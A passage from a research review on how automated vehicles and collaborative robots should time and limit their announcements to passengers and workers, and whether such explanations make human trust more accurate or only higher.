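The message about a later arrival came during a break in the counting task, which fits the earlier finding that interruptions do less harm between tasks. But the message about the blocked drop-off point came in the middle of a video, and its interruption rating fell just as far, so a pause in the passenger's task can't fully explain the drop. Perhaps the event already takes some of the passenger's attention, and a message at the same moment overloads them. Hamid and colleagues tried only one length of delay, so we don't know whether a five-second delay would have worked as well.

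One passenger was "comfortable with delay, but not with losing the update completely." An update about the drop-off point is still useful 20 seconds later, but if the car waits that long to explain why it yielded to a pedestrian, it may already be hundreds of metres down the road.

### What silence did

The results for silence are harder to interpret because of the questionnaire's wording. Passengers reported whether "the vehicle's communication" had interrupted them and whether it had helped them understand the event. A silent car communicates nothing, so it was almost bound to score low on both interruption and usefulness. The three silent events account for nearly all of the selective car's overall loss of usefulness, so that loss doesn't show how much passengers missed the information.

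The appropriateness rating is more informative because it covered decisions to stay silent as well as decisions to speak. Passengers clearly preferred silence only for the slight slowdown. For the pedestrian and the work zone, they had no clear preference, even though they were watching the road and could see both.

Passengers who saw the pedestrian couldn't tell whether the car had too. One trusted the car's decisions least when it was silent, because they didn't know whether the automation had noticed the event for the right reason. Another said that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event." Others were glad the car didn't announce things they could easily see through the windshield.

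*Illustration: what silence means.* What a passenger can infer from silence depends on how often the car normally speaks. Suppose a car fails to detect one pedestrian in a hundred, and announces a share *a* of those it does detect. Then:

*chance that the car missed the pedestrian, given silence = 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × (1 − a))*

| Share of detected pedestrians announced | Chance that silence means a miss |
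|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 50% |
| All | 100% |

If a car announces every pedestrian it detects, a supervising driver who sees a pedestrian but hears no announcement has a reason to brake. A complete commentary could therefore help the driver in a way that ratings of interruption don't capture. This works only if the driver notices the missing announcement in time, and a missing sound is easy to overlook. For a passenger, who has no brake pedal, noticing it would mostly cause worry.

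If a car announces only some events, a passenger who has heard it announce an ambulance may reasonably wonder why it did not announce a pedestrian. Hamid and colleagues suggest, but did not test, separating acknowledgement from explanation, so that the car briefly confirms it has detected an important event and gives the details later or not at all.

Silence is most troubling when something is wrong. In *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, Deng and He (2026) describe one of their own rides in a commercial robotaxi in China. The car began to drive abnormally slowly, and Deng panicked and could not find an emergency button. After a call to customer service, a remote safety driver stopped the car, but nobody explained what had happened. Every car in *When2Talk* worked properly, so its passengers never had to work out whether silence was deliberate or a sign of a fault.

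### Why some passengers liked silence more

Before the rides, participants in *When2Talk* rated their trust in automated vehicles at an average of 3.5 out of 7. Those with more prior trust were much more favourable to silence. Across the three silent events, prior trust correlated with preference for the selective car's decisions at .79 when measured by trust ratings and .78 when measured by appropriateness ratings, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

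Prior trust was not significantly related to how interrupting people found the messages (−.14). People with low and high prior trust largely agreed that speech interrupted them, but they disagreed about whether the interruption was worthwhile. A passenger who already assumes the car has seen a pedestrian learns little from being told, while a doubtful passenger gets some evidence that it has.

This also suggests that the nearly equal trust averages, 4.95 and 4.96, combine two groups with opposite opinions. If the relation is roughly linear, the published figures imply that a passenger who began with a trust of 5 rated the selective car's decisions about 1.2 points higher than the other car's, while one who began at 2 rated them about 1.1 points lower.

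However, a preference for silence doesn't show that a passenger's trust is calibrated. The trusting passengers were right in this simulation because the car never failed. If a car did miss pedestrians, the same people might be the slowest to question its silence.

### Wider pupils

Hamid and colleagues also measured pupil size during the two events in which passengers were watching the road. When the pedestrian crossed, pupils widened by 0.16 millimetres on average with the silent car and narrowed by 0.06 with the car that spoke. At the work zone, they widened by 0.26 with the silent car and 0.17 with the one that spoke.

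Hamid and colleagues take this as a sign that passengers kept responding to visible events when the car didn't announce them. That is a fair reading, but pupils also widen with effort, surprise and fear, and when someone looks at a darker part of the scene. The silent car's passengers may have been more attentive, or they may have been working harder to understand the scene or worrying about whether the car would stop.

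The pupil measurements are slight evidence that these short messages did not strain passengers' attention, since strain should have made pupils widen more with speech. But the experiment had no other measure of workload and no pupil data from the phone tasks, where a message was more likely to compete with what the passenger was doing.

### Which events need explaining?

A car that announces only some events needs a way to choose which ones. In *To Explain or Not to Explain*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) asked 18 people, most of them college students, to watch 38 short driving videos and imagine being passengers. The videos had no explanations, and after each one participants rated from 1 to 10 how necessary an explanation would have been.

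The average rating ranged from 2.27 for one scene to 8.22 for another, so people did not want the same commentary in every scene. They also disagreed about individual scenes. The standard deviation within a scene averaged 2.97, about what it would be if people had picked numbers from 1 to 10 at random (2.87). They agreed most about a sudden stop and least about a car gradually speeding up. People the researchers classed as aggressive drivers gave ratings 18% lower than those classed as cautious.

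| Kind of scene | Correlation with need for an explanation |
|---|---|
| Near-crash | 0.18 |
| Merging or changing lanes | 0.12 |
| Slowing down | 0.11 |
| Pedestrians | 0.02 |
| Stop sign | 0.01 |

Later work, such as *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024), cites this experiment as support for explaining mainly dangerous moments. The support is weak because a correlation of 0.18 means that whether a scene was a near-crash accounted for about 3% of the variation in ratings.

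Shen and colleagues suggest that people want an explanation when something unexpected happens, but they left this idea for later research. Nobody needs to ask why a car slows down at a stop sign, for example. People watching a video at home may also feel less need for an explanation than people in a moving car, because they don't feel the risk. Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2024) raise this objection in *TimelyTale*. They instead recorded when passengers asked for explanations while riding on real roads in a car the passengers believed was driving itself.

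*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (Braoui, Bouali and Farhi, 2026) describes a system, tested in a traffic simulation, that applies a similar rule. The passenger asks the car to drive fast, drive comfortably or stop. One language model checks whether the car's action conflicts with that request, for example because the car is braking for a red light when the passenger wanted to go faster. If it does, another model writes an explanation of one or two sentences.

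Braoui and colleagues judged the car's explanations most helpful when it had to delay or override a request. Explanations of minor adjustments, such as small changes of speed, gave "limited added value". No passengers took part, so these were the researchers' own impressions. The system explained minor adjustments even though it was instructed to treat ordinary driving as needing no explanation.

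Unneeded explanations also give the car more chances to say something wrong. In one example that Braoui and colleagues present as a success, the car announced that it was accelerating to "smoothly merge with traffic ahead". The simulated road had one lane in each direction and the car could only change its speed, so it is unclear what "merge" meant here.

### Constant pictures are not constant speech

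Evidence from real roads suggests passengers may welcome constant information if it doesn't interrupt them. The mixed-reality study *What and When to Explain?* compared displays that stayed on with displays that appeared only in risky traffic. One display marked objects the car had detected, such as buses, bicycles and pedestrians. Another used a heat map to show where the danger was, and a third combined the two.

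According to MIT CSAIL, a computer science laboratory that took part in the study, constantly displaying detected objects reduced anxiety and raised trust. The combined display raised passengers' confidence in the car's decisions when shown only occasionally. The researchers concluded that a car could time its explanations by the level of risk, particularly when passengers have too much information.

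*Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces* leaves out that last condition and reports the result as a general preference for explanations in risky traffic over continuous ones. Kim and colleagues, some of whom ran the original study, say only that people prefer explanations adapted to risk when there is otherwise too much information. So the number of messages can't be judged apart from their content and form.

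A constant display could also help when the car makes no announcement. If the display outlines a pedestrian, the car doesn't need to announce that it has detected one. This would reassure passengers who are watching the road, but not those watching a video.

### What robotaxi riders ask for

Deng and He interviewed 18 driverless taxi riders in China in October and November 2025, and took 22 rides themselves. Most of the riders wanted explanations when something unusual happened, such as hard braking or a long stop. A few also wanted the car to announce routine moves, such as lane changes.

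The riders complained mainly about messages that told them nothing new. A woman who had taken 67 rides said that the car sometimes mentioned complex traffic, but always in the same words. Another rider's robotaxi met a second one at a turn, and neither moved for ten or twenty minutes while the screen kept repeating that there was a car ahead. Riders in such a situation wanted to know how long they would have to wait or whether they could change the route, and more frequent messages of the same kind wouldn't have told them.

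Deng and He conclude that more explanation isn't always better, and recommend letting passengers adjust how the car explains itself. Passengers could choose whether it speaks when something happens or only when they ask, whether it informs or reassures them, and whether it uses sound or text. In an emergency, the car would give essential information whatever the settings. *When2Talk* supports letting passengers choose, because no single setting would have pleased both its trusting and its doubtful passengers.

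Still, these are stated preferences, and nobody has tested whether riders would choose settings that serve them well. Explanations on request don't interrupt passengers, but a passenger has to notice something odd before asking about it. Deng and He acknowledge that the riders were all under 30, and older passengers may want something different.

### Annoyance or distrust?

The best evidence that frequent messages bother people comes from *When2Talk*, in which passengers rated the car after finishing all their rides with one version of it. The car that always spoke scored 3.98 for disruption, and the selective car scored 2.02. Overall satisfaction did not differ reliably (4.71 for the car that always spoke and 5.17 for the selective car).

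There is no comparable evidence that frequent messages lowered trust. The event ratings make an average change of more than half a point unlikely. The ratings after the rides are less conclusive. Trust was 4.66 for the car that always spoke and 5.08 for the selective one, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference from −0.20 to 1.05. In both sets of ratings, passengers rated their trust in the car's decisions to speak or stay silent, not in its driving, so the experiment can't rule out that frequent messages raised or lowered trust in the driving.

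The study was also too short to show what annoyance leads to. The car that always spoke made six announcements to each passenger in a session of about an hour. All 41 participants were between 19 and 30 years old, and most had never been in an automated vehicle. Daily riders might get used to the messages or grow tired of them. Shen and colleagues suggested in 2020 that passengers who hear too many explanations might switch them off, stop listening and miss an important one, or not mind at all.

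For a driver who has to supervise the car, reacting in time matters more than liking the messages. Wang's *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving* reports a simulator experiment in which 39 drivers preferred more information but may have responded more slowly to hazards when they got it.

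## What happens when robots announce their moves?

A driver hearing an automated car's announcement can usually see the hazard, but a worker beside a cobot is often looking down at a screw or an edge while the arm moves off to one side. The arm may be heading for the spot where the worker's hand will be a second later. Drills and compressors can drown out a quiet tone, and a worker with both hands full can't press a button to ask what is happening.

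A worker and a cobot also have to take turns. When the cobot drills a panel that the worker is holding, the worker needs to know where the arm is going so they can stay clear of it. They also need to know whose turn it is so they don't waste time. Often they can tell from the work, because a finished hole is easy to see.

A cobot can announce its plans more reliably than a car can, because its next move comes largely from its own program. A car has to predict traffic, so an announcement made half a minute ahead may turn out wrong. A cobot can announce most moves early and correctly, unless it has to change its path to avoid the worker. Announcements can save the worker from being startled or having to jump back, but they don't replace the physical safeguards that machinery law covers.

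### Ways to signal a move

Li, Chiossi and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration*, compare the main channels. Lights, displays and gestures can show a place precisely, but people may miss them in cluttered surroundings. Sound reaches people who are looking elsewhere, though noise can mask it and it can irritate. Vibration is discreet and works in a noisy workshop, but it can't convey much. In practice, each kind of signal also requires something from the worker:

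| Signal | What it conveys best | What the worker has to do | When it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light on the robot | A move is about to start | Keep the robot in view and know the code | Bright or cluttered surroundings |
| Picture projected on the bench | Where the arm will go | Look at the bench | Hands or parts block the beam |
| Path drawn in a headset | The whole planned movement | Wear the headset and look towards the path | The drawing covers the workpiece |
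| Speech | Plans and reasons | Listen for a second or more | Noise or conversation |
| Tone | Something is about to happen | Remember what the tone means | Noise or similar tones |
| Vibration | "Ready" or "watch out" | Wear a device and know the code | A power tool shakes the same hand |
| Shape of the movement | Which object the arm will reach | Watch the arm | An obstacle forces a detour |

Projection suits a worker who is already looking at the bench. *Projecting Robot Intentions Through Visual Cues* (2023) describes a system that projects a warning sign onto the object the robot is about to handle, so the worker doesn't have to work out which object a light or tone refers to. The paper also says there is "ample evidence" that projecting a robot's intentions improves collaboration. A more recent experiment with a cobot, described below, supports this for one kind of task, though it did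 not test projection by itself.

Engineers can also change the movement itself. Wang, Küçüktabak and colleagues (2025) explain in *CoRI* that a "legible" movement makes the robot's goal clear to someone watching. Suppose an arm has to reach for the left-hand one of two neighbouring boxes. The shortest path may start almost straight ahead, which doesn't reveal the target, so a legible path swings left early instead. This adds no lights or sounds to the workshop, but the longer path takes more time. If each reach took 0.3 seconds longer (an invented figure), a thousand reaches would add five minutes to the shift.

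A motor that whirs just before a robot's arm moves can signal the move, even if no one designed it to. Li and colleagues advise designers to make sure that such incidental sounds agree with the deliberate signals. If the whir always comes half a second before the move, a beep added at the same time as the whir gives an experienced worker no new information.

### Two papers on what to signal

Chiossi and colleagues wrote *Designing Intent* as a position paper for a workshop in June 2025. It draws on the AIMotive project, in which a person and a cobot assemble parts together, and it offers designers a three-dimensional grid for sorting messages:

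- the content, by SAT level (current state, reasoning or prediction)
- the scope of the task it concerns: "operational" for an immediate action, "tactical" for the next few steps, or "strategic" for long-term goals
- the channel: sight, hearing or touch

This gives 27 cells for single-channel messages. A light that flashes before the drill moves into position conveys the current state, concerns an immediate action and uses sight. "I will now assemble the left panel" is a spoken prediction, which they classify as strategic.

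Designers can use the grid to see which kinds of message a robot relies on and which it never gives. Chiossi and colleagues note, for example, that vibration seldom conveys long-term plans. But a cell may be empty for a good reason, since a production schedule would probably be hard to convey through a vibrating wristband.

Their main practical advice is to give short cues about the robot's state during fast work, early enough to avoid surprise, and to explain its plans only when the worker has attention to spare. This fits the evidence that interruptions do less harm between tasks than in the middle of one. They cite only one work for their warning that excessive or badly timed messages can cause overload and distrust, which they list as a 2019 driving study by Wintersberger and colleagues called *What can I say?*.

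Chiossi and colleagues also tell designers to balance the density and timing of messages, but the grid has no dimension for either. A cobot that flashes once per hole and one that flashes ten times per hole fall into the same cell. Scope doesn't capture timing, because a worker could hear about the left panel five minutes or one second before the cobot starts on it.

In a paper published in December 2025, Li and colleagues extend the grid to drones, cars and other machines. They call the scope dimension "when", although it still describes how far ahead the content reaches rather than when the message arrives. They also advise taking experience into account, since people who know a task well can often infer what the robot will do from a brief cue about its state, while newcomers may need reasons and predictions.

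The older paper gives better advice on timing, which is to allow enough time to avoid surprise. In the newer paper, Li and colleagues say that cues about the robot's state typically have to arrive "within milliseconds of an impending action", but people need longer than that to react. In the tracking experiment with spoken phone numbers, participants took 0.62 seconds just to begin responding to a sound. A cue that comes 50 milliseconds before the arm swings may explain the movement, but it comes too late to help the worker get out of the way.

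Both papers propose ways to communicate but do not test them. Li and colleagues mention "several pilot deployments" but report no data from them, so designers can use the grid as a checklist but not as evidence that a particular message will work.

### When cues slow the work and when they speed it up

Arntz, Eimler and Hoppe (2021) note in *A Virtual Sandbox Approach to Studying the Effect of Augmented Communication* that experiments with physical robots are costly and difficult, partly because of safety. This helps explain why researchers often use videos or virtual reality instead.

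Biton, Cohen and Shoval (2026), in *Analysing Stress and Perceived Safety in Human-Cobot Collaboration*, studied 80 engineering students working with a real cobot. In one task, a student and the cobot stood across a table from each other and took turns adding wooden blocks to a tower. A camera tracked the student's hand, and the cobot placed its next block once the hand had left the shared area. The researchers compared no added cues with a spoken cue such as "Now it's your turn", a signal on a screen, and both together.

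Students finished fastest without any cues. This makes sense because students can tell whose turn it is when they see the cobot place a block. At 2.5 words a second, "Now it's your turn" takes about 1.6 seconds, and a student who waited for the end of the sentence would lose that much time on every turn. Biton and colleagues don't give the completion times, so the actual delay may have been smaller.

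Students nevertheless rated speech and screen together higher than either alone for comfort, understanding and trust. A designer who relied on those ratings might add cues to a job that people did fastest when the robot was silent. In the Stanford driving experiment, by contrast, drivers disliked the message that seemed to help them.

Cues are more valuable when people can't see the robot. Kassem, Ungerböck and colleagues (2022), in *What Is Happening Behind The Wall?*, had 20 people work in virtual reality with a robot they couldn't see. They tested sound, visual cues, vibration and all three together against no cues. Visual cues significantly improved efficiency and user experience and affected cognitive load. Sound helped slightly less, and people were divided about vibration. All three together produced the highest efficiency and the lowest cognitive load.

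More signals therefore don't always mean more mental work. A person who knows nothing about a hidden robot has to guess what it is doing, and a cue can remove the need to guess. Three cues for the same event may also be easier to take in than three separate messages, because the person has only one thing to understand. The result doesn't show what would happen if the robot used the three channels to report different events at the same time.

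Richer cues also worked better in Biton and colleagues' other task, in which a student and the cobot pulled strings to guide a ball along a path. The student controlled one direction and the cobot the other, and they had to move simultaneously and keep adjusting to each other. Besides speech and a screen, the researchers tested a projector that displayed instructions, the robot's intentions and its status in the workspace. Richer cues led to faster times, and the projected display gave the fastest times and the best ratings.

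It's less clear why the projected display worked. Spoken cues such as "Pull left" told students what to do rather than what the cobot was about to do, and the projected display also included instructions. Students may have gained more from the instructions than from knowing the cobot's intentions. Separating these effects would require comparing a display that shows only the instructions with one that shows only the cobot's next move.

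The heart measurements are ambiguous too. With the projected display, students showed more activity in the part of the nervous system that prepares the body for action. Biton and colleagues interpret this as productive engagement, because students did well and liked the display. Yet when the same activity rose after the cobot moved unexpectedly, they interpreted it as stress. The measure can't distinguish engagement from strain, and students could have experienced both.

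Biton and colleagues also made the cobot's messages late, incomplete or contradictory in some trials. These faults moderately increased stress and raised cognitive workload. So even a few poor messages can burden people, and for a simple job, an unreliable announcement may be worse than none.

### What a status display changes

A message can also save attention if the worker then looks at the robot less often. Lagomarsino, Lorenzini and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Pick the Right Co-Worker* with 14 students and staff at an Italian laboratory. Each person assembled aluminium parts in three sessions of up to ten minutes, while an assistant fetched five pieces from a storage area.

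| Assistant | How the participant got a part | Information about the assistant's actions | Median workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | Chose it on a tablet | No status display | 56.7 |
| Silent robot | Authorized every movement on a tablet | None | 52.5 |
| Robot with a status display | Moved on to the next assembly instruction | Current action shown on a monitor | 40.3 |

Lagomarsino and colleagues used a camera to estimate where participants turned their heads, and measured "collaboration burden" as the share of time participants spent looking towards the assistant. This share was 7.8% higher with the silent robot than with the human assistant, and fell when the robot displayed its actions.

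This evidence for the display is weaker than it looks because the status messages appeared on the same monitor as the assembly instructions. Someone who checked on the robot there would count as looking at the instructions rather than at the assistant, so the burden measure could fall even if people spent just as much time keeping track of the robot.

The robot with the display also did more by itself. Participants no longer had to authorize each movement, and the researchers had shown them in detail how to pause the robot and correct mistakes. Any of these changes could have lowered the workload. Testing this same robot with the display on and off would show how much the messages contributed.

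Experience with robots also mattered. Among the eight people new to working with robots, median trust was significantly lower with the silent robot (24.5) than with the human assistant (34.5). Their trust in the informative robot did not differ significantly from their trust in the human assistant. The six people with experience trusted the silent robot about as much as the human assistant. These groups are small, but the pattern fits Li and colleagues' advice to give newcomers more information.

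The display was also undemanding. It showed when the robot was reaching for a part, grasping it, delivering it and handing it over. That is about 20 status lines for five deliveries in a session of up to ten minutes, or roughly two a minute, and participants could ignore them. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about a cobot that speaks every time it moves.

Information may also change how people react to a robot's mistakes. Kluy and Roesler (2021), in *Working with Industrial Cobots*, showed videos to 124 people online and varied both the information about a cobot and its error rate. People considered the cobot safer and more intelligent when they had more information about it. They also trusted it more when it was more reliable, and reliability affected trust more when they had little information.

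Kluy and Roesler think carefully chosen information can counteract the negative effects of failures. Whether that is desirable depends on the failure. If a cobot drops a screw and explains that it will pick up another, a worker has little reason to distrust it. But if a cobot often moves to the wrong place, information that limits the loss of trust could leave the worker too relaxed. The arm also can't hit people watching a video, so their sense of safety may differ from that of someone standing next to it.

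### Fuller speech from a robot that touches people

Wang and colleagues tested spoken announcements with people who had nothing else to do. Their 16 participants sat with robots that simulated washing or shaving an arm or brought them a spoonful of food. In some trials, language models of the time described the robot's goal, its movement and anything the person needed to do. In others, the robot used a fixed phrase that named the nearest body part, such as "I'm moving towards your elbow". In the rest, it stayed silent.

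People felt significantly better able to predict the robot's actions when it gave full descriptions than when it used the fixed phrase or stayed silent. They also found it clearer what they should do, which matters when a robot is holding out a spoon and waiting for them to take a bite.

The fixed phrases were shorter than the full descriptions, but they also scored lower for accuracy. Wang and colleagues used another language model to estimate how likely each sentence was to be supported by an accurate account of the robot's plan. The full descriptions averaged 0.95 in all three tasks, while the fixed phrases averaged 0.88 for washing, 0.70 for shaving and 0.69 for feeding. Some of the apparent benefit of more detail may therefore have come from better accuracy. A short, accurate phrase such as "I'm bringing you some food" would have been a fairer comparison.

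The robot spoke its first sentence before it moved, but it began each later movement halfway through the sentence announcing it. A 15-word sentence at 2.5 words a second takes six seconds, so the person would get three seconds' notice and hear the rest while the arm was moving. That may be fine for someone sitting still, but a worker lining up a panel would need the important words first, such as "Left, towards your elbow", and any reason afterwards.

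The experiment measured understanding but not trust, comfort or perceived safety. It can't show whether someone who receives the same care every morning would still want the full description after a week.

### Speech every two or three seconds

There is almost no factory evidence on whether a cobot can communicate too much. None of the cobot experiments above took place in a working factory. They compared kinds of cue or amounts of information, but did not test how often a cobot could repeat the same kind of message before it became a burden. The closest evidence is from the block-building task, which went fastest without cues, but that experiment only compared having cues with having none.

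The sessions were also far shorter than a shift. A cobot that sounds a tone every 40 seconds would sound 720 tones in an eight-hour shift, while each session in Lagomarsino and colleagues' experiment had about 20 status lines. We don't know whether workers would stop noticing the tones, come to rely on them, or find a way to switch them off.

*Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (Young, Lian and colleagues, 2026) examined guidance for blind people and is one of the few robot studies to vary how often messages came. A four-legged robot led 12 people along an indoor hallway as they held a handle on its back. Two were blind or visually impaired, and the other ten were sighted and wore eye masks. A language model generated spoken messages about obstacles and, in two of the three versions, the route.

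| Content | Camera images used per message | Interval between messages | Satisfaction (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles | 1 | 3 seconds | 3.30 |
| Obstacles and route | 1 | 3 seconds | 3.74 |
| Obstacles and route | 4 | 2 seconds | 3.26 |

People were significantly more satisfied with messages about obstacles and the route when they came every three seconds rather than every two (p = .038 after correction for multiple comparisons). Trust was also higher with the less frequent messages (3.81 versus 3.49), but the difference was not significant after correction (p = .063). Satisfaction and trust were so closely related (a correlation of .949) that both questionnaires may largely have measured whether people liked the robot.

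The faster version also used more camera images to avoid missing obstacles, so the content of its messages may have differed too. The drop in satisfaction therefore can't be attributed to frequency alone. Adding the route at the same three-second interval raised satisfaction, though not significantly after correction. Because messages were limited to eight words, the route information could make them more useful without making them much longer.

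The intervals describe how often the system requested a new message from the language model, and many of the messages probably took longer than that to say. One example from the faster version reads "Person left 4.7m. Continue forward, path clear ahead." With the distance spoken in full, that's 11 words, or 4.4 seconds at 2.5 words a second. At thirty such messages a minute, the system would generate 132 seconds of speech for every minute of walking. Even at four words a second, each message would take almost three seconds.

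The slower version had the same problem to a lesser extent. The robot must have cut messages short, skipped some or fallen behind, but Young and colleagues don't say which. If it fell behind, people may have heard about a chair after they had passed it. Their lower satisfaction would then reflect late information as well as too much of it. Before recruiting participants, a designer can check that each message is shorter than the gap before the next.

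In both versions that included the route, the robot sometimes announced turns that didn't exist. If the share of errors stays the same, a robot that speaks every two seconds instead of every three makes 50% more false statements a minute. One sighted participant said they were less satisfied when the robot's words didn't match its movement.

Sighted participants reported overload with the faster messages, but the two blind or visually impaired participants did not. These two liked hearing about an obstacle twice, first from a distance and again when it was close. Young and colleagues suggest that they needed frequent updates to keep track of an unfamiliar place. They may also have been more used to finding their way by listening than sighted participants who had just put on an eye mask. Two people are too few to settle this, but their responses show how testing with blindfolded volunteers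 could lead designers to remove messages that blind users want.

Both also valued how certain the robot sounded. One said that "it wasn't guessing", although the robot could not detect walls or support beams and some participants had minor collisions with them. A confident voice can make a message easier to act on, but it does not warn the listener when the robot has missed something.

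## Do messages make trust more accurate, or only higher?

Many of the experiments described so far measured trust with a questionnaire. If a driver's trust rises from 4 to 5 out of 7 once the car starts explaining itself, the scores alone don't show which rating better matches the car's reliability. Nobody has worked out what rating fits a machine that is right 80% of the time. Drivers might even give a car a high rating because it announces wrong decisions in a confident voice.

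To test whether trust has become more accurate, researchers have to let the machine be wrong sometimes and watch what people do. Neither the Michigan timing experiment nor *When2Talk* did this.

### How to measure calibration

The simplest measure compares reliance with reliability. If a machine's advice is right 80% of the time and the operator accepts 95% of it, the operator relies on it too much. But the comparison doesn't show whether the operator accepts the right advice. An operator who accepted 80% of the advice at random would match the machine's reliability but catch its errors only by luck.

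Discrimination is the ability to tell good advice from bad. Researchers often measure it with a number called d′ ("d-prime"), which comes from signal detection theory:

*d′ = z(H) − z(F)*

*H* is the share of correct advice that people accept, and *F* is the share of wrong advice they accept. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.40) is −0.25. A d′ of 0 means people accept wrong advice as readily as correct advice.

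The table compares a sparse display with two fuller ones, using invented figures for 100 recommendations, 80 of them correct. With the sparse display, people accept 80% of the correct recommendations and 40% of the wrong ones, so their d′ is 0.84 − (−0.25) = 1.09.

| | Correct advice accepted (H) | Wrong advice accepted (F) | d′ | Recommendations accepted | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
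| Sparse display | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | 72 | 76 |
| Display A | 90% | 60% | 1.03 | 84 | 80 |
| Display B | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | 76 | 88 |

Display A makes people accept more of the machine's advice, but they get no better at telling good advice from bad. Display B helps them accept more good advice and reject more bad advice. Either display might raise trust ratings. Comparing reliance with reliability would not show which display is better either, because the gap is the same size for both. People accept four recommendations too many with A and four too few with B.

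Display A still raises the number of right decisions from 76 to 80, because most of the advice is correct and people accept more of it. They accept eight more pieces of good advice and four more pieces of bad advice. The display does more harm than good if accepting bad advice is more than twice as harmful as rejecting good advice, which could easily be the case when bad advice sends a robot's arm towards someone's hand.

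A companion measure, *c*, describes how strongly people lean towards accepting:

*c = −[z(H) + z(F)] ÷ 2*

Negative values of *c* mean a bias towards acceptance. Display A moves *c* from −0.29 to −0.77, while display B leaves it almost unchanged at −0.22. An experiment that reports both numbers can therefore show whether a message improved people's judgement or only made them more inclined to accept.

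Mercado's vehicle displays, for example, worked much like display B. The average acceptance rates imply a d′ of about 0.8 when people saw only the plan and 2.1 when they also saw the reasons and uncertainties.

### Better at accepting, no better at rejecting

The 2024 experiment with uncrewed vehicles, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, measured discrimination directly. Its 131 students each completed 200 missions, with up to 25 seconds for each, and the aid recommended the wrong vehicle in a quarter of them. Everyone used the sparse display for half of the missions and the full one for the other half. These are the averages for students who received no further information:

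| | Sparse display | Full display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 85% | 91% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 28% | 27% |
| d′ (averaged over students) | 1.79 | 2.18 |
| Bias, *c* | −0.23 | −0.40 |
| Trust (1–5) | 2.29 | 2.58 |

The full display helped students tell good advice from bad, so their trust became more accurate as well as higher. But nearly all of the improvement came from accepting more good advice. Students still accepted more than a quarter of the bad advice, even though the full display contained the evidence against it, such as a missing symbol for rain or a wrong number added to a score.

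Those acceptance rates imply that students chose the right vehicle in about 82% of missions with the sparse display and 87% with the full one. In 20 practice missions without advice, the same group chose correctly 84% of the time. The comparison is rough because the practice missions may have been easier, but it suggests that advice with little explanation may not have helped.

One possible reason for the poor rejection rate is that students did not check the full display closely enough. Checking was also harder because the researchers put harmless errors in some correct recommendations, so that students couldn't simply reject the advice whenever they spotted a mistake.

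Expecting errors seems to help. In an earlier experiment that the 2024 paper summarizes, Gegoff and colleagues (2023) told people how reliable the aid was before each block of missions. Fuller information helped people reject bad advice when they knew the aid was unreliable, but they still accepted too much bad advice when they knew it was usually right. In an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), people with more information accepted more wrong advice and were worse at telling good advice from bad.

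In the RoboLeader experiment, by contrast, adding a reason led people to accept wrong advice less often. Fuller information can evidently help people reject it, but a designer can't count on that without testing the display with wrong advice.

### Telling people how sure the machine is

If people check more carefully when they expect errors, a machine could help them by flagging its doubtful advice. In the 2024 experiment, about half of the students saw a label showing whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation. They had learned in training that these labels meant the aid was right 90% and 60% of the time, which matched its actual accuracy.

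Overall, the labels did not improve discrimination. Average d′ was 1.98 with them and 1.99 without. Students did use them, though:

| | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 26% | 36% |
| Time for a correct decision | 12.0 seconds | 10.3 seconds |

The labels made students more cautious with doubtful advice and less cautious with confident advice. The researchers think these shifts cancelled out because the two labels were equally common. When the aid gave confident advice that was wrong, which happened in 5 of every 100 missions, students were more likely to follow it.

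The labels did contain useful information. A student who accepted all the highly confident advice and rejected the rest, without looking at the map, would have accepted 60% of the correct advice and 20% of the wrong advice, for a d′ of about 1.1. In principle, students could have combined the labels with their own checks and distinguished correct from wrong advice better than with either alone, but the full display did not help them do so.

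Confidence information has worked better when it separated good advice from bad more sharply. The 2024 paper describes an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in which pilots had an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. The aid was right 89% of the time when it reported high confidence but only 25% when it reported low confidence. Pilots who saw this information were less likely to follow wrong advice than those who knew only the aid's overall reliability. Many of them rejected all low-confidence advice, including the quarter that was correct. Doing the same would have been a mistake with the students' aid, which was right more often than not even when it was only somewhat confident.

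*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) tested a more direct remedy in the same kind of vehicle task. When a participant's trust was inappropriate, a message told them to take their time and check the display carefully. This feedback did not make participants' use of the advice more accurate or increase the benefit of a fuller display, which again improved accuracy, decision time, workload and trust.

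A reminder to be careful may fail because it doesn't show which advice is wrong. A person who already checks every mission but misses the errors needs better evidence, and a reminder only makes the checking slower. This could also explain why the fuller display helped where the feedback did not, although the experiment was not designed to test that explanation.

### Uncertainty displays in cars

A car rarely gives advice that the driver can accept or reject, so researchers need other signs of reliance. According to *How Can I Trust You?* (2025), a driver who trusts the automation in a Level 3 car will probably leave it on and monitor the driving less. Well-calibrated drivers would look up when the automation is likely to fail and spend more time on other things when it is working well.

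Helldin and colleagues (2013) tried to calibrate drivers' trust with seven bars on the instrument panel that showed how uncertain the car was. Drivers who saw the bars took over faster than a control group and spent longer on other tasks. This is good evidence of calibration because a general rise in trust would more likely have slowed the takeovers, while a general fall would have reduced the time spent on other tasks.

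*Automation transparency* (Kunze, 2019) reports similar benefits in a driving simulator. Displaying uncertainty helped drivers calibrate their trust and understand what was happening before a critical situation, which led to safer takeovers. Eye tracking indicated that drivers adjusted where they looked according to the level of uncertainty. However, the visual display also significantly raised workload and made other tasks harder.

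Some of that extra effort may be unavoidable. A driver who looks up as uncertainty rises has less attention left for a tablet, but the road matters more then. The display would waste effort, though, if drivers also had to keep checking it on an easy stretch of motorway. Measuring workload separately for easy and difficult stretches would show how much of the extra effort was useful.

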